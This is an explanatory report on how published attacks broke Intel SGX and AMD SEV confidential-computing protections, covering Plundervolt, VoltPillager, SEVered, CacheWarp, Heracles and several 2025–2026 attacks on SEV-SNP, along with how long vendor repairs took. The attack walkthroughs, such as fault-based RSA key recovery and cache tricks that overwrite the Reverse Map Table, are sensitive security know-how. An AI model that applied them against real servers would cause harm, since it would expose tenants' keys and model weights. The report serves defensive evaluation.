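The dates in the table don't measure how quickly Intel can redesign a circuit after a flaw is reported. Coffee Lake Refresh stopped Foreshadow, Ice Lake was free of CacheOut and Sapphire Rapids was free of Downfall, but Intel presented the new circuit as an answer to the attack only in the case of Foreshadow. The first chip without the CacheOut flaw was on sale before the report, and the first SGX chip without the Downfall flaw followed its report by five months. Designing and manufacturing a processor usually takes years, so these two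 chips must have been nearly finished or already in production when the flaws were reported. Intel may have removed the flaws while fixing related problems or by changing the design for other reasons.

None of the four flaws strictly needed a new chip. An old machine could keep its guarantee after each update, though Foreshadow also required the owner to turn hyper-threading off, and Downfall required accepting slower software. In all four cases, microcode had some control over the leaking part and could empty a cache, overwrite a buffer or change how an instruction behaved.

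Two generations of Intel chips also left related flaws in place or introduced new ones. Coffee Lake Refresh inherited the flaws behind CacheOut and Downfall. Ice Lake inherited the Downfall flaw and introduced the one behind ÆPIC Leak. defuse.ca, which keeps a dated list of attacks on SGX, describes CacheOut in particular as a sign that the understanding of processor bugs and the ability to fix them are immature.

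The evidence for the second reading is somewhat skewed, because a flaw becomes publicly known only when someone looks for it and publishes. SGX attracted a lot of attention, and several of the same researchers worked on both Foreshadow and CacheOut. A less studied product could have just as many flaws but fewer published ones. These four attacks are also too few to support a rate, such as one new flaw per generation.

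The SGX attacks count against a rule of trusting only the newest chips. A developer who followed that rule when choosing SGX servers in the summer of 2021 would have picked Ice Lake and avoided Foreshadow and CacheOut. A year later, ÆPIC Leak could extract attestation keys from those servers, while the older Coffee Lake Refresh machines the developer had rejected were immune.

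## Plundervolt and repairs that switch a feature off

Plundervolt, disclosed in December 2019, lowers the processor's voltage until an enclave makes calculation errors, whereas Foreshadow and its successors read an enclave's secrets without disturbing its calculations. Intel could not change how the transistors in existing chips behave at low voltage, so it locked the interface that let software lower the voltage.

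### Wrong results inside the enclave

A processor's power consumption rises in proportion to its clock frequency and to the square of its supply voltage. Chip makers therefore keep the voltage low, but each frequency requires a minimum voltage. If the voltage falls below that minimum, signals may not get through the longest chains of circuits before the next clock tick, and the processor can store a wrong result. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented register that let privileged software raise or lower the voltage in steps of about a millivolt. Hobbyists had worked out how to use it to save power and reduce heat.

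A hostile operating system can write to that register. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues lowered the voltage by 100 to 260 millivolts just before an enclave started work and restored it afterwards. Too small a drop had no effect and too large a drop crashed the machine, but in between, some calculations went wrong while everything else kept running. Additions and bit shifts still came out right, but multiplications and the processor's built-in AES encryption instructions did not, presumably because they use longer chains of circuits.

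SGX checks the integrity of enclave memory and halts the machine if someone has altered it. This check did not help because the error occurred inside the processor, before the result reached memory. SGX then encrypted and protected the wrong value like any other.

The researchers tested nine SGX chips of six models, from Skylake to Coffee Lake Refresh, and made all of them fail. A tenth chip, an older Xeon without SGX, did not respond to the register. Chips of the same model differed considerably. One Core i3-7100U ran stably at up to about 250 millivolts below its normal voltage, while two others of that model crashed at about 160 below. Temperature also changed the voltage at which errors appeared.

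### From a wrong result to a key

With RSA, a widely used method for signatures and encryption, a single wrong result can reveal the private key. The public key contains a number *n*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. To save time, many programs sign or decrypt by calculating once modulo *p* and once modulo *q*, then combining the two results into the final result *y*.

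Suppose the low voltage corrupts only the half that uses *p*. The faulty result *y′* then still agrees with *y* modulo *q*, so the difference between them is a multiple of *q* but not of *p*. The attacker can find *q* by computing a greatest common divisor, which is easy even for very large numbers:

> q = gcd(y − y′, n)

For example, if *p* = 5 and *q* = 7, then *n* = 35. If the correct result is 12 and the faulty one is 33, the difference is 21, and the greatest common divisor of 21 and 35 is 7. A variant of the method uses the original input and the public key in place of the correct result, so the attacker needs only one faulty output. Murdock and colleagues recovered a full 2048-bit key from an enclave this way. Their first attempts failed, probably because the low voltage had corrupted both halves of the calculation, so they restored the normal voltage partway through.

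Plundervolt also recovered a 128-bit AES key in a couple of minutes by comparing a correct and a faulty encryption of the same data. This method does not directly apply to AES-GCM, a common mode that mixes a fresh number into each encryption.

Cryptography that checks its own results would not have been enough. Programs also use multiplication to work out where an item is stored in memory, and a wrong product can send an enclave to the wrong address. In one demonstration, an enclave looked up a program's author in a list of approved authors. The fault produced an address outside the enclave, where the attacker had placed a false entry, so the enclave approved the program. The attack needed a list of about 530,000 entries to work reliably, so few real enclaves would be open to this exact attack. But the code that Intel's development kit adds to even a minimal enclave contains 23 multiplications,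 and Microsoft's equivalent contains 203.

The researchers could also corrupt the instruction that derives an enclave's keys from the secret in the processor's fuses. They warned that the wrong keys might reveal something about that secret, which no update can replace, but left the analysis to future work.

### Locking the voltage

Murdock and colleagues reported the flaw to Intel on June 7, 2019, and two other groups reported it independently in August. *V0LTpwn* (2019), by one of those groups, also demonstrates faults in SGX enclaves on several processor designs. Intel (2019) published its advisory on December 10 and had firmware updates ready for system manufacturers. The advisory covers the 6th to 10th generations of Core processors and several families of small Xeon servers. A month earlier, Intel's *2019.2 IPU* (2019) had announced firmware for a related flaw in the voltage interface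 of Xeon Scalable processors, which did not yet support SGX. Intel rated that flaw only as a denial-of-service risk.

Other repairs would have kept the feature but were harder. The processor could restore the normal voltage whenever it entered an enclave, but a voltage change needed a few tenths of a millisecond to take effect, which would slow every entry. All the cores also shared one supply, so software on another core could lower the voltage again while the enclave was running. Limiting the register to safe values would have required Intel to test each chip at every frequency, and the safe values shift as a chip ages. Checking results inside the enclave adds little computation for RSA, but Murdock and colleagues estimated that it would double the time an AES encryption takes.

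Intel's repair combines an updated BIOS, which disables the voltage interface when the machine starts, with new microcode that includes the interface's state in attestation. The BIOS change alone would give a remote developer little assurance, because SGX does not trust the BIOS and a hostile operator could install a version that leaves the interface open. With the new microcode, the processor derives different attestation keys depending on whether the interface was disabled at startup. If the operator leaves it open, a verifier can detect this and refuse the machine.

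The processor still adjusts its own voltage to its workload, and the owner loses only the ability to change the default settings. Murdock and colleagues call the power savings from even slight undervolting significant but do not measure them. Dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so running at 5% less voltage and the same frequency cuts it by about 10%. Only operators who had used the register to lower the voltage would lose that saving.

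### The machines whose makers left out the lock

Intel could finish its part in six months, but it says in its answers to customers that it cannot control when manufacturers release BIOS updates. The updates also differed between manufacturers. For *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) installed the latest BIOS on three test machines. Intel's own small desktop had gained an option to disable the interface, but the ASRock and MSI boards still allowed software to lower the voltage. Dell had removed the function from some machines without offering an option.

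Servers had the same problem. *Remote attestation still returns "configuration needed" with latest bios and microcode update* (yunfeng7854, 2020), a thread on Intel's support forum, describes a Dell and a Lenovo server that Intel's attestation service kept flagging for Plundervolt, although Lenovo listed the flaw as fixed. In July 2020, almost seven months after disclosure, newer microcode and changed BIOS settings had not cleared the warning. Intel's moderator concluded that the manufacturers had not implemented the lock bit and that the owner could only ask them to add it.

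Another user, xunf, had a Dell desktop with the same warning. Intel's support staff replied that the flaw could not be mitigated on a machine whose BIOS did not expose the lock. They added that many customers receive such warnings and choose to trust the machine anyway. These individual cases show that firmware time can be longer than patch time even when the firmware only has to set one switch, but they can't be used to estimate how many machines lacked the lock.

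### VoltPillager

On most motherboards, a separate chip called the voltage regulator supplies the processor's power. The processor sets the voltage by sending the regulator commands over a three-wire bus. Chen and colleagues worked out the format of these commands and found that the regulator could not check who sent them. They built a device for about $30 from an ordinary microcontroller board, connected it to two of the wires and sent their own commands.

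The device does not use the register that Intel locked. On the Intel desktop, with the latest BIOS and microcode and the software interface disabled, the researchers repeated the RSA attack and got faulty results that let them calculate the private key. On the ASRock board, they used the device to extract an AES key from an unmodified sample enclave that Microsoft distributes for encrypting files. They got the fault they needed in less than 15 seconds and computed the key in about two minutes.

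VoltPillager was also more precise than the software attack. Murdock and colleagues had needed more than 100,000 repetitions of a multiplication to produce an error, but Chen and colleagues needed as few as 1,680. They also found a new kind of fault, in which the processor appeared to write a value to memory slightly late, so the next instruction read the old value. This could make an enclave skip a limit check and write past the end of a list.

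The researchers reported the attack on March 13, 2020. Intel replied on May 5 that opening the case and tampering with the hardware was "out of scope for SGX threat model", and that it had not designed the Plundervolt patches to stop such attacks. Intel did not plan to address the issue further. Chen and colleagues object that cloud companies and much of the research literature present SGX as protection against server operators, who can open the case. Other physical attacks have led to the same dispute.

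Intel had no simple way to extend the lock. Authenticating the commands would not be enough, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Microcode could watch the supply voltage, but the existing measurement provides only about 1,000 readings a second. A typical voltage dip from VoltPillager can be as short as 20 microseconds, a fiftieth of the gap between readings. Chen and colleagues conclude that a defence in the processor would need new circuits, such as the fast voltage monitors found in smartcards. Until then, an enclave's developer could repeat vulnerable calculations and compare the results, but doing this by hand for a large existing program would take too much work.

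### Does a lock count as a full repair?

The patch leaves the chip's circuits unchanged, so the multiplier still gives wrong answers at low voltage. The repair can still be complete, because every processor fails outside its operating range, and SGX's guarantee requires only that an attacker cannot push the chip out of that range while an enclave is running.

The flaw's classification depends on how the attacker reaches the voltage regulator. Under Intel's threat model, the lock restores the original guarantee but removes a feature. If the threat model includes someone who can open the server, as Murdock and colleagues assumed it did, the lock is only a partial repair. VoltPillager on its own is classified as "no repair, out of scope", and stopping it inside the processor would require new silicon.

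Murdock and colleagues also raised the possibility that software might find other ways to control the power supply. Some boards, mainly for servers and gaming, have a second bus to the voltage regulator. Chen and colleagues found that voltage changes sent over this bus override the processor's own requests, so a lock inside the processor does not prevent them. *PMFault* (2023) describes faults caused in server CPUs through management interfaces, and notes that people had considered purely software-based undervolting of Intel processors impossible after the lock. The lock closed only the register that the 2019 attacks used, so a clean attestation report does not prove that nobody can alter the voltage.

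### Hyper-threading and the conditions for a quick repair

The repair of Foreshadow also required switching off a feature, hyper-threading. Attestation flags a machine that has hyper-threading on, just as it flags one with an unlocked voltage interface. For another SGX flaw, Intel requires the processor's integrated graphics to be disabled, and attestation flags machines that leave them on.

Few server owners change the default voltage, so disabling that control affects few of them. Hyper-threading speeds up ordinary programs as well as enclaves, and Murdock and colleagues call the performance loss from turning it off significant, though they again give no figure. An operator who rents out the same server for other work therefore has more reason to leave hyper-threading on.

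Switching off a dangerous function can be a quick repair if the machine can do its job without it and the chip already has a switch that firmware can lock until the next restart. Microcode must also be able to read the switch and include its state in attestation. Intel could add this reporting after selling the chips, but only because the switch already existed. This kind of repair would not work for Foreshadow, which exploits a cache lookup, because every program depends on the cache. It would not work for VoltPillager either, because the processor has to draw power from outside and has no switch that prevents someone from tampering with the supply.

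The owner also needs a way to switch the feature off. In the thread that yunfeng7854 started, another developer recalled working with Intel's ComputeStick, a miniature computer, when attestation began to require that hyper-threading be off. The processor could run without hyper-threading, but the BIOS had no option to disable it.

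## AMD SEV: guarantees that arrived only with later chip generations

Foreshadow was a bug, because it broke a guarantee Intel had made for SGX. The weaknesses in early versions of AMD's SEV were mostly design omissions. A malicious hypervisor could defeat these versions using functions that worked as AMD had documented them, because the chip had no mechanism to stop it. A vendor can often patch a bug, but with an omission the owner may have to wait for a new chip that has the missing mechanism.

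A vendor can also excuse a flaw by saying it never promised to prevent it, so it matters what AMD promised. AMD's original threat model for SEV, quoted in *Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines* (Hetzelt and Buhren, 2016), included an attacker who "can potentially execute malware at the higher privileged hypervisor level", but the text offered only "additional assurances to help protect" the virtual machine. Researchers could tell from AMD's public documents that SEV encrypted memory without checking whether anyone had altered it, but someone who read only the threat model might have expected more protection. A later white paper (AMD, 2020) says the threat model of SEV and SEV-ES assumes a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, which may contain exploitable flaws but is not trying to attack its guests. An AI developer who distrusts the operator also needs protection from a malicious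 hypervisor.

### Registers the hypervisor could read

The first version of SEV encrypts a virtual machine's main memory but does not protect its registers, the small storage locations inside each core that hold the values the processor is working on. Whenever the virtual machine stops so that the hypervisor can handle an event, such as a request to a device, the hypervisor can read and change those registers, which might hold part of a key.

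Hetzelt and Buhren studied the design from AMD's documentation before any SEV chip was on sale, and stressed that they had not broken a real chip. They noticed that the hypervisor handled an unencrypted control block containing some of the virtual machine's state. In their demonstrations, a hypervisor changed this state to make the guest run selected fragments of its own code, which read or wrote encrypted memory for the attacker. They also showed how to turn off the tenant's configured encryption.

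AMD published a white paper on SEV-ES (Encrypted State) in February 2017. With SEV-ES, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's registers when the virtual machine stops, and AMD says it can also detect malicious changes to them. But the hypervisor still needs some register values, such as data that a program wants to send to a device, so the processor raises a new exception inside the guest. The guest's handler for this exception decides which values to reveal and inspects what the hypervisor returns (Lenovo, 2022).

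Microcode alone could not have provided this guarantee. It helps save the registers, but the guest operating system and the hypervisor also needed new code to exchange values through the exception.

### Did the first EPYC chips support SEV-ES?

AMD's documents differ on which EPYC generation introduced encrypted registers (SEV-ES). The company's online feature table lists them as new with the second generation, the EPYC 7002, which went on sale in August 2019. But *Using SEV with AMD EPYC™ Processors*, an AMD user guide (Gonzalez Villalobos and Hernandez, 2023), lists SEV-ES among the features of the EPYC 7001, which went on sale in June 2017. *Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP*, a set of AMD slides (Singh, 2021), also names both generations.

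The user guide is the better evidence because it explains how to configure the feature. On a 7001 server, a BIOS setting divides the chip's 15 keys between virtual machines with SEV-ES and those with plain SEV, which would be pointless if the chip lacked SEV-ES. However, AMD recommends leaving the setting at "Auto" or 1, and the guide explains for later chips that a value of 1 leaves no keys for SEV-ES and so disables it. The first-generation hardware therefore supported SEV-ES, but AMD did not encourage customers to use it there.

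The feature table probably reflects when customers could buy a supported product. VMware supports SEV-ES only on the 7002 and later chips. In October 2020, TechPowerUp (2020) quoted a VMware manager calling vSphere 7 the first hypervisor with full SEV-ES support. Linux added guest support in version 5.10 and host support in version 5.11, around the turn of the year. Hiding registers from the hypervisor thus did not strictly require a new chip, but owners of first-generation servers had to wait for software that arrived more than three years after the hardware.

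### A web server that returns the wrong page

The hypervisor also controls where a virtual machine's memory is physically located. The virtual machine uses its own page numbers, and the hypervisor keeps a table that maps each one to a physical page. SEV and SEV-ES both left this table under the hypervisor's control.

In *SEVered*, Morbitzer, Huber and colleagues (2018) used the table to make a virtual machine reveal its own memory. Suppose a web server in the virtual machine offers a public price list. The list fills guest page 42, which the hypervisor has placed in physical page 700. The server's private key is in guest page 77, which is in physical page 900. The hypervisor can read both physical pages but sees only ciphertext.

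The hypervisor now changes its table so that guest page 42 maps to physical page 900, then requests the price list over the network as a customer would. To answer, the server reads guest page 42. The memory controller handles this as a legitimate read by the virtual machine, so it fetches physical page 900 and decrypts it with the virtual machine's encryption key. The server then sends the hypervisor the decrypted page, which contains the private key. SEV makes the encryption depend on the physical address, but this does not prevent the attack because the private key stayed at the same physical address.

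The hypervisor must first find the guest page that holds the price list. It can mark all the guest's pages as absent, request the list and record which pages cause a fault. It then requests a different file and rules out the pages that the server used both times. In an example from Morbitzer and colleagues, the server uses pages 4, 8, 15, 16, 23 and 42 for the wanted file and 3, 8, 12, 15, 16, 23 and 27 for the other, which leaves 4 and 42. In a second round, the server does not use page 4 for the wanted file, and the remaining candidates are 16 and 42. Page 42 is the most likely location because it is a candidate in both rounds.

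The researchers tested the attack on an EPYC 7251, a first-generation chip. Even with other clients making 50 random requests a second, they needed at most 23 seconds to narrow the served file's location to a handful of pages on both web servers they tried. They then extracted memory at 79.4 KB a second, one page per request. At that speed, copying the virtual machine's full 2 GB would take about seven hours. A larger file would speed up the extraction, and an attacker who wanted only a key could search the pages that the server uses when it opens an encrypted connection.

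AMD told Threatpost that it had never claimed SEV would protect memory against this type of attack, and that it was working on protection against malicious hypervisors. The guest's own software could not defend against the attack in practice, because it would have to keep hashes of its memory in a safe place and check them constantly. Morbitzer and colleagues expected the slowdown to be intolerable and concluded that AMD had to modify SEV itself.

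### Ciphertext moved from one address to another

A hypervisor could also alter the encrypted data without changing the table. SEV encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, but the encryption is not authenticated, meaning that SEV stores nothing that would reveal a change. An attacker who writes random ciphertext produces only random data in the guest, but AMD's encryption method let attackers do more than that.

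To make the same data look different at different addresses, the memory controller mixes each block with a value called a tweak, which it derives from the address. It does this before and after encrypting. If *E* is encryption with the virtual machine's key, *T(a)* is the tweak for address *a* and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit (giving 1 where they differ), a block *m* is stored as:

> c = E(m ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

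Someone who knows the tweaks can copy this block to another address *b* after adjusting the outer layer:

> c′ = c ⊕ T(a) ⊕ T(b)

When the guest reads address *b*, the memory controller removes the outer tweak, decrypts, and removes the inner tweak. The guest receives:

> m ⊕ T(a) ⊕ T(b)

For example, if blocks were only four bits long, with *m* = 1001, *T(a)* = 0101 and *T(b)* = 0011, the guest would read *m* ⊕ *T(a)* ⊕ *T(b)* = 1111. An attacker without the key can predict this value if they know the original contents of the block, such as part of a public file. By choosing suitable blocks, they can place their own data or code in the guest.

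The defence therefore depended on keeping the tweaks secret. *Secure Encrypted Virtualization is Unsecure* (2017) describes working them out on a Ryzen computer with a related AMD encryption feature. On the same machine, an attack on simulated SEV gained administrator rights in the guest in tens of seconds. In May 2020, Luca Wilke and colleagues presented SEVurity, an attack that injected code into virtual machines protected by SEV-ES. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) credits Wilke's group with finding that the 16-byte tweaks contained only 4 bytes of unpredictable data.

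Better tweaks would have made such attacks harder, but they would not have stopped a hypervisor from putting an old block back at its original address. The memory controller would have to store and check extra data for every block to detect this. The original SGX did so, which severely limited how much memory it could handle (Wilke, 2025, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*). Microcode runs in the processor cores and cannot add such a check to the encryption circuits in the memory controller. AMD left the encryption unauthenticated in SEV-SNP too, but prevented the hypervisor from writing to the guest's memory.

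### The Reverse Map Table, step by step

SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging) is the first version of SEV that AMD designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor. It guarantees that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. It enforces this mainly through the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records the owner of each page of physical memory.

1. When the server starts, software creates the table in memory, with one entry for every 4 KB page that virtual machines may use. Software cannot write to the table directly and has to use new processor instructions. (Later attacks on SEV-SNP targeted this start-up phase.)
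2. The hypervisor assigns a physical page to a virtual machine. The entry now names the machine as the owner and gives the guest page at which the physical page must appear. The processor marks the entry as not yet validated.
3. The virtual machine accepts the page with an instruction that only it can use for its own memory, and the processor marks the entry as validated.
4. Whenever the virtual machine uses a private page, the processor translates the address as before and then looks up the physical page in the RMP. If the owner, the guest page or the validation mark is wrong, the processor denies access and raises an exception.
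5. The processor also checks writes by everyone else, including the hypervisor, and a separate unit does the same for devices. Only a page's owner can write to it. The processor caches the results so that it does not have to repeat the lookup at every access.

In the web server example, the RMP entry for physical page 900 gives guest page 77. When the hypervisor redirects guest page 42 to it, the numbers do not match and the server's read fails. The hypervisor could first change the entry to 42, but the processor would then clear the validation mark, and the guest would get an exception for a page it had already validated. The guest can therefore detect the attack and shut down. This works only if the guest never validates the same guest page twice, so part of the guarantee depends on the guest's software.

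The table also stops the hypervisor from copying or restoring ciphertext, since both require writing to a page that belongs to the guest. The table doesn't protect a page that the hypervisor has moved to disk, so the security processor adds an authentication tag before the move and verifies the page's contents and location when the page returns.

AMD says that enforcing SEV-SNP's memory integrity guarantee takes new CPU hardware as well as firmware. The processor translates memory addresses in circuits and checks the reverse map table (RMP) at the end of that translation, but the circuits in the EPYC 7001 and 7002 series lack this check. Microcode could not add it for devices either, because a network card writing to memory does not run CPU instructions.

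SEV-SNP also let tenants verify that patches were installed. Under SEV and SEV-ES, a tenant had to trust the security processor's own report of its firmware version. SEV-SNP derives the key that signs attestation reports from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of the trusted components, including the microcode. Old firmware therefore cannot sign a report with a newer version's key.

The EPYC 7002 series went on sale 15 months after SEVered was published and had no protection against the attack. AMD gave a talk on protection against malicious hypervisors at a Linux conference in November 2019 and published the SEV-SNP white paper in January 2020. The first chips with SEV-SNP, the EPYC 7003 series, followed in March 2021.

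### Ciphertext that the hypervisor can still read

The RMP does not check what the hypervisor reads because, according to AMD's white paper, encryption already protects the data. But SEV's encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A hypervisor that monitors an address can tell when its contents change and when an earlier value returns.

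CIPHERLEAKS, published in August 2021, applied this to the encrypted registers. Each time a virtual machine stopped, the processor saved its registers at the same address. The attacker could stop the machine repeatedly, build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to register values, and use it to recover cryptographic keys. Schlüter and colleagues report that CIPHERLEAKS and a follow-up attack took between 0.5 and 8.53 seconds to recover a key.

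AMD's fix mixes a new random value into the registers each time the processor saves them. Microcode could do this because it already wrote the registers to memory. It could not protect the rest of the guest's memory this way, because the memory controller encrypts that memory without involving microcode. Follow-up attacks targeted that memory instead. Among them, CipherSteal extracted input data from neural networks, and HyperTheft extracted model weights.

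Readable ciphertext broke a guarantee, although it doesn't fit either category neatly. AMD had promised confidentiality since the first version of SEV, and letting the hypervisor read ciphertext undermines that promise. But every circuit worked as designed. AMD deliberately left the hypervisor's reads unchecked, as it had left the page table under the hypervisor's control in 2017.

The earlier attacks could only recognise values that repeated. Heracles, which Schlüter and colleagues reported to AMD in January 2025, can also identify values that appear only once. SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor ask the security processor to move a guest's page to another physical address, for instance to defragment memory. The move re-encrypts the page with the tweak for its new address. An attacker who controls the hypervisor records the ciphertext of a secret block, moves the page that holds it elsewhere, and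 moves a page containing a guess to the original address. If the ciphertexts match, the guess was right. The attacker can get guesses into the guest's memory by sending it network packets.

Guessing a whole 16-byte block at once is infeasible because it has 2¹²⁸ possible values. But programs often write data one byte at a time, and the researchers found a way to make Linux's normal copying routine do so. If an attacker already knows the rest of the block, each new byte takes at most 256 guesses, so a 16-byte key takes at most 4,096.

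The attack took 1.3 seconds on average to recover a random byte, so a 16-byte key would take about 21 seconds. At the same speed, a gigabyte of model weights would take about 41 years. The attack could still expose weights stored on an encrypted disk by recovering the disk key, because the buffer where Linux keeps that key meets the attack's conditions. The researchers tested the attack on a third-generation chip and confirmed that fourth- and fifth-generation chips offered the same page-moving function.

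AMD told Schlüter and colleagues that new firmware would restrict page moves, but described this as a feature, not a response to their report. AMD published the specification in May 2025, and its website now offers firmware of that version for the EPYC 7003, 9004 and 9005. The restriction stops the attack on chips already sold, but a cloud company that uses it loses a way to move guest memory to disk or to combine scattered pages. Schlüter and colleagues did not know whether the restriction also covers a separate memory-moving engine, which AMD disables by default.

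Ciphertext hiding goes further by making the hardware check the hypervisor's reads as well as its writes. A brief by AMD lists it for the EPYC 9005, which uses the Zen 5 core design and went on sale in October 2024. Most SEV-SNP servers in use when Schlüter and colleagues wrote lacked the necessary hardware. The researchers could not turn the feature on even in their own Zen 5 machine. The processor reported support for it and the firmware version should have been sufficient, but initialisation failed. The feature is also off by default, so buying a Zen 5 server does not by itself hide the ciphertext.

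### CacheWarp and the chips AMD did not patch

CacheWarp, published in November 2023 by researchers from the CISPA centre in Germany and Graz University of Technology in Austria, broke the central guarantee of SEV-SNP. Values that a virtual machine writes usually wait in a cache before they reach main memory, and an old instruction called INVD empties the caches without saving their contents. A malicious hypervisor could run INVD at the right moment to discard the guest's latest write, so that the guest then read the older value still in main memory. The RMP did not catch this because the hypervisor had neither written to the page nor remapped it. The researchers used CacheWarp to log in without a password and to gain administrator rights.

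AMD released microcode for the EPYC 7003, and the 9004 was not affected. AMD offered no fix for the 7001 and 7002, saying that it had not designed SEV and SEV-ES to protect the integrity of guest memory and that these chips do not have SEV-SNP.

AMD's reason matches its SEV-SNP white paper, which almost four years earlier had presented protection against replayed memory as new and had assumed a benign hypervisor for the older versions. The reason also makes technical sense. Even with INVD blocked, a hypervisor on a 7001 or 7002 could return old data to the guest by a simpler method than CacheWarp, saving an encrypted page and putting it back later.

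But the argument shows only that a patch would have achieved little, and leaves open whether microcode could have changed INVD on the older chips. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the original threat model, which included malware in the hypervisor. INVD did the same thing on all three generations, yet CacheWarp is a bug on the third and part of an older omission on the first two.

### From publication to a cured chip

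| Weakness | First publication | Repair for chips already sold | First chip with a cure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible registers | December 2016 | SEV-ES, once software supported it | EPYC 7001, June 2017 | 6 months |
| Page remapping | December 2016 | None | EPYC 7003, March 2021 | 51 months |
| Moving ciphertext | December 2017 | None | EPYC 7003, March 2021 | 39 months |
| Readable ciphertext (CIPHERLEAKS) | August 2021 | Microcode, for saved registers only | EPYC 9005, October 2024 | 38 months |
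| Page moves (Heracles) | 2025 | Firmware that restricts moves | EPYC 9005, October 2024 | None, as the chip came first |
| CacheWarp | November 2023 | Microcode for the EPYC 7003 only | EPYC 9004, November 2022 | None, as the chip came first |

The interval for page remapping starts in 2016, when Hetzelt and Buhren used the technique to replay captured login data. It falls to 34 months if counted from SEVered, the first demonstration on a real SEV chip. The interval for moving ciphertext is only 10 months if counted from SEVurity, but AMD had already announced SEV-SNP when SEVurity appeared.

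As with Intel's chips, the short intervals do not measure how fast AMD can redesign a circuit. Page remapping is better evidence of that speed because no update could fix it and AMD built the RMP partly to stop it, but nobody outside AMD knows when work on SEV-SNP began.

A fixed chip also protects no one until software supports it. When Singh presented SEV-SNP in August 2021, the Linux patches for it were still under review. In October 2023, 31 months after the EPYC 7003 went on sale, AMD was still telling operators in its user guide to use development versions of Linux until the main version included the patches.

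## AMD SEV-SNP since 2025: how long repairs by update take

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published seven attacks that break SEV-SNP on chips that have the Reverse Map Table. Five corrupt the table's set-up or the memory accesses of AMD's security processor, and two exploit the processor cores. AMD responded to all seven with updates for chips it had already sold, so their dates help show how long such repairs take. The chips use AMD's Zen 3 (EPYC 7003), Zen 4 (EPYC 8004 and 9004) and Zen 5 (EPYC 9005) core designs.

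### A table that has to protect itself

On a server with 1 TB of memory, the RMP can have about 268 million entries. That is too many to keep on the processor, so AMD stores the table in main memory, where a hypervisor could normally overwrite it. To prevent this, the RMP also has entries for the pages that hold it.

Those entries protect nothing until they are written, which Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, call a catch-22. To solve this, AMD has the security processor write the first entries while a temporary barrier keeps the main cores away from that part of memory. When the table is ready, the security processor lifts the barrier and the cores start enforcing the RMP's rules.

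An attacker who corrupts this step can defeat the protection of every confidential virtual machine that later runs on the server. For each virtual machine, the security processor keeps a page of metadata containing a measurement of the machine's initial contents and a setting that allows or forbids debugging. Normally the RMP stops the hypervisor from changing this page. Without that protection, the hypervisor can turn debugging on and use the security processor's debug commands to read and write the virtual machine's memory.

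The hypervisor can also replace the measurement, so the attestation report describes a program the tenant trusts while a different one runs. As with Foreshadow, a key service could then send the decryption key for model weights to a thief's program.

### RMPocalypse

The temporary barrier operates at the memory controller. It blocks writes on their way to main memory but has no effect on values still waiting in a core's cache. *RMPocalypse* (2025), the researchers' summary of the attack, describes how a hypervisor can use this gap:

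1. As the set-up begins, the hypervisor writes its own value to an address inside the future table. The value stays in the cache.
2. The security processor fills in the table in main memory, behind the barrier.
3. The security processor lifts the barrier, and the cores begin to check new writes against the RMP.
4. The hypervisor flushes its cache, and its value overwrites part of the finished table.

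Neither protection stops the last step. The barrier is gone, and the RMP check happens before a value enters the cache, but this value entered the cache before the checks began. One 8-byte write is enough if it changes the entry that protects the table, because the hypervisor can then alter all the other entries. The attack affected Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, which were all the designs with SEV-SNP, and it succeeded every time.

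### Four ways to corrupt the security processor's memory accesses

The security processor reaches main memory through the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD chip that connects its cores, memory controllers and devices. Privileged software on the main cores can change some of the fabric's settings. Four later attacks use those settings to interfere with what the security processor reads or writes. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, call these interconnect corruption attacks.

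Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, diverts the security processor's writes so that they never reach memory. Some addresses in a computer lead to devices instead of memory, and the fabric has separate routing rules for them. Contrary to AMD's documentation, the fabric applied the device rules first, even to the security processor's memory requests. An attacker could therefore send the writes that set up the RMP to a device address. The RMP kept its initial zeros, and the security processor continued as if the writes had succeeded.

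Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack has a 100% success rate and was confirmed in a test on Zen 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to security-processor firmware that failed to verify a lock. The bulletin describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists repaired firmware for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

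BreakFAST redirects the security processor's reads and writes into the part of the fabric that carries configuration commands. The hypervisor can then use the security processor to change settings that it could not reach itself. A May bulletin by AMD (2026) does not name BreakFAST, but two of its entries fit the attack and credit the ETH Zurich researchers. AMD attributes the flaws to missing locks on registers that control input and output. One flaw lets an attacker alter device routing and affects Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. The other is more serious, but AMD lists it only for Zen 4 and Zen 5. AMD warns that it could let an attacker run code on the security processor, which also signs attestation reports.

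Staleus makes the security processor work with outdated data without changing memory routing. When a component reads memory, the fabric normally checks the cores' caches for a newer copy. Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, found that the hypervisor could change a register that turns off this check for the security processor. The security processor then read old values from main memory while the cores held newer ones. A core could also overwrite the security processor's writes when it later emptied its cache. The researchers used this to forge a virtual machine's metadata and turn on debugging. The attack always worked in their tests on an EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135 (Zen 5). It requires control of the hypervisor but no physical access and no particular program in the victim's virtual machine.

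Mior, made public in November 2026, again changes the routing, this time sending data to a device that the attacker controls. *Mior* (2026) explains that the security processor's start-up checks still pass. The device was a graphics card, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers believe that the security processor reads its values back to check them, and a graphics card has memory that can return them. Meanwhile, part of the real table stayed uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself.

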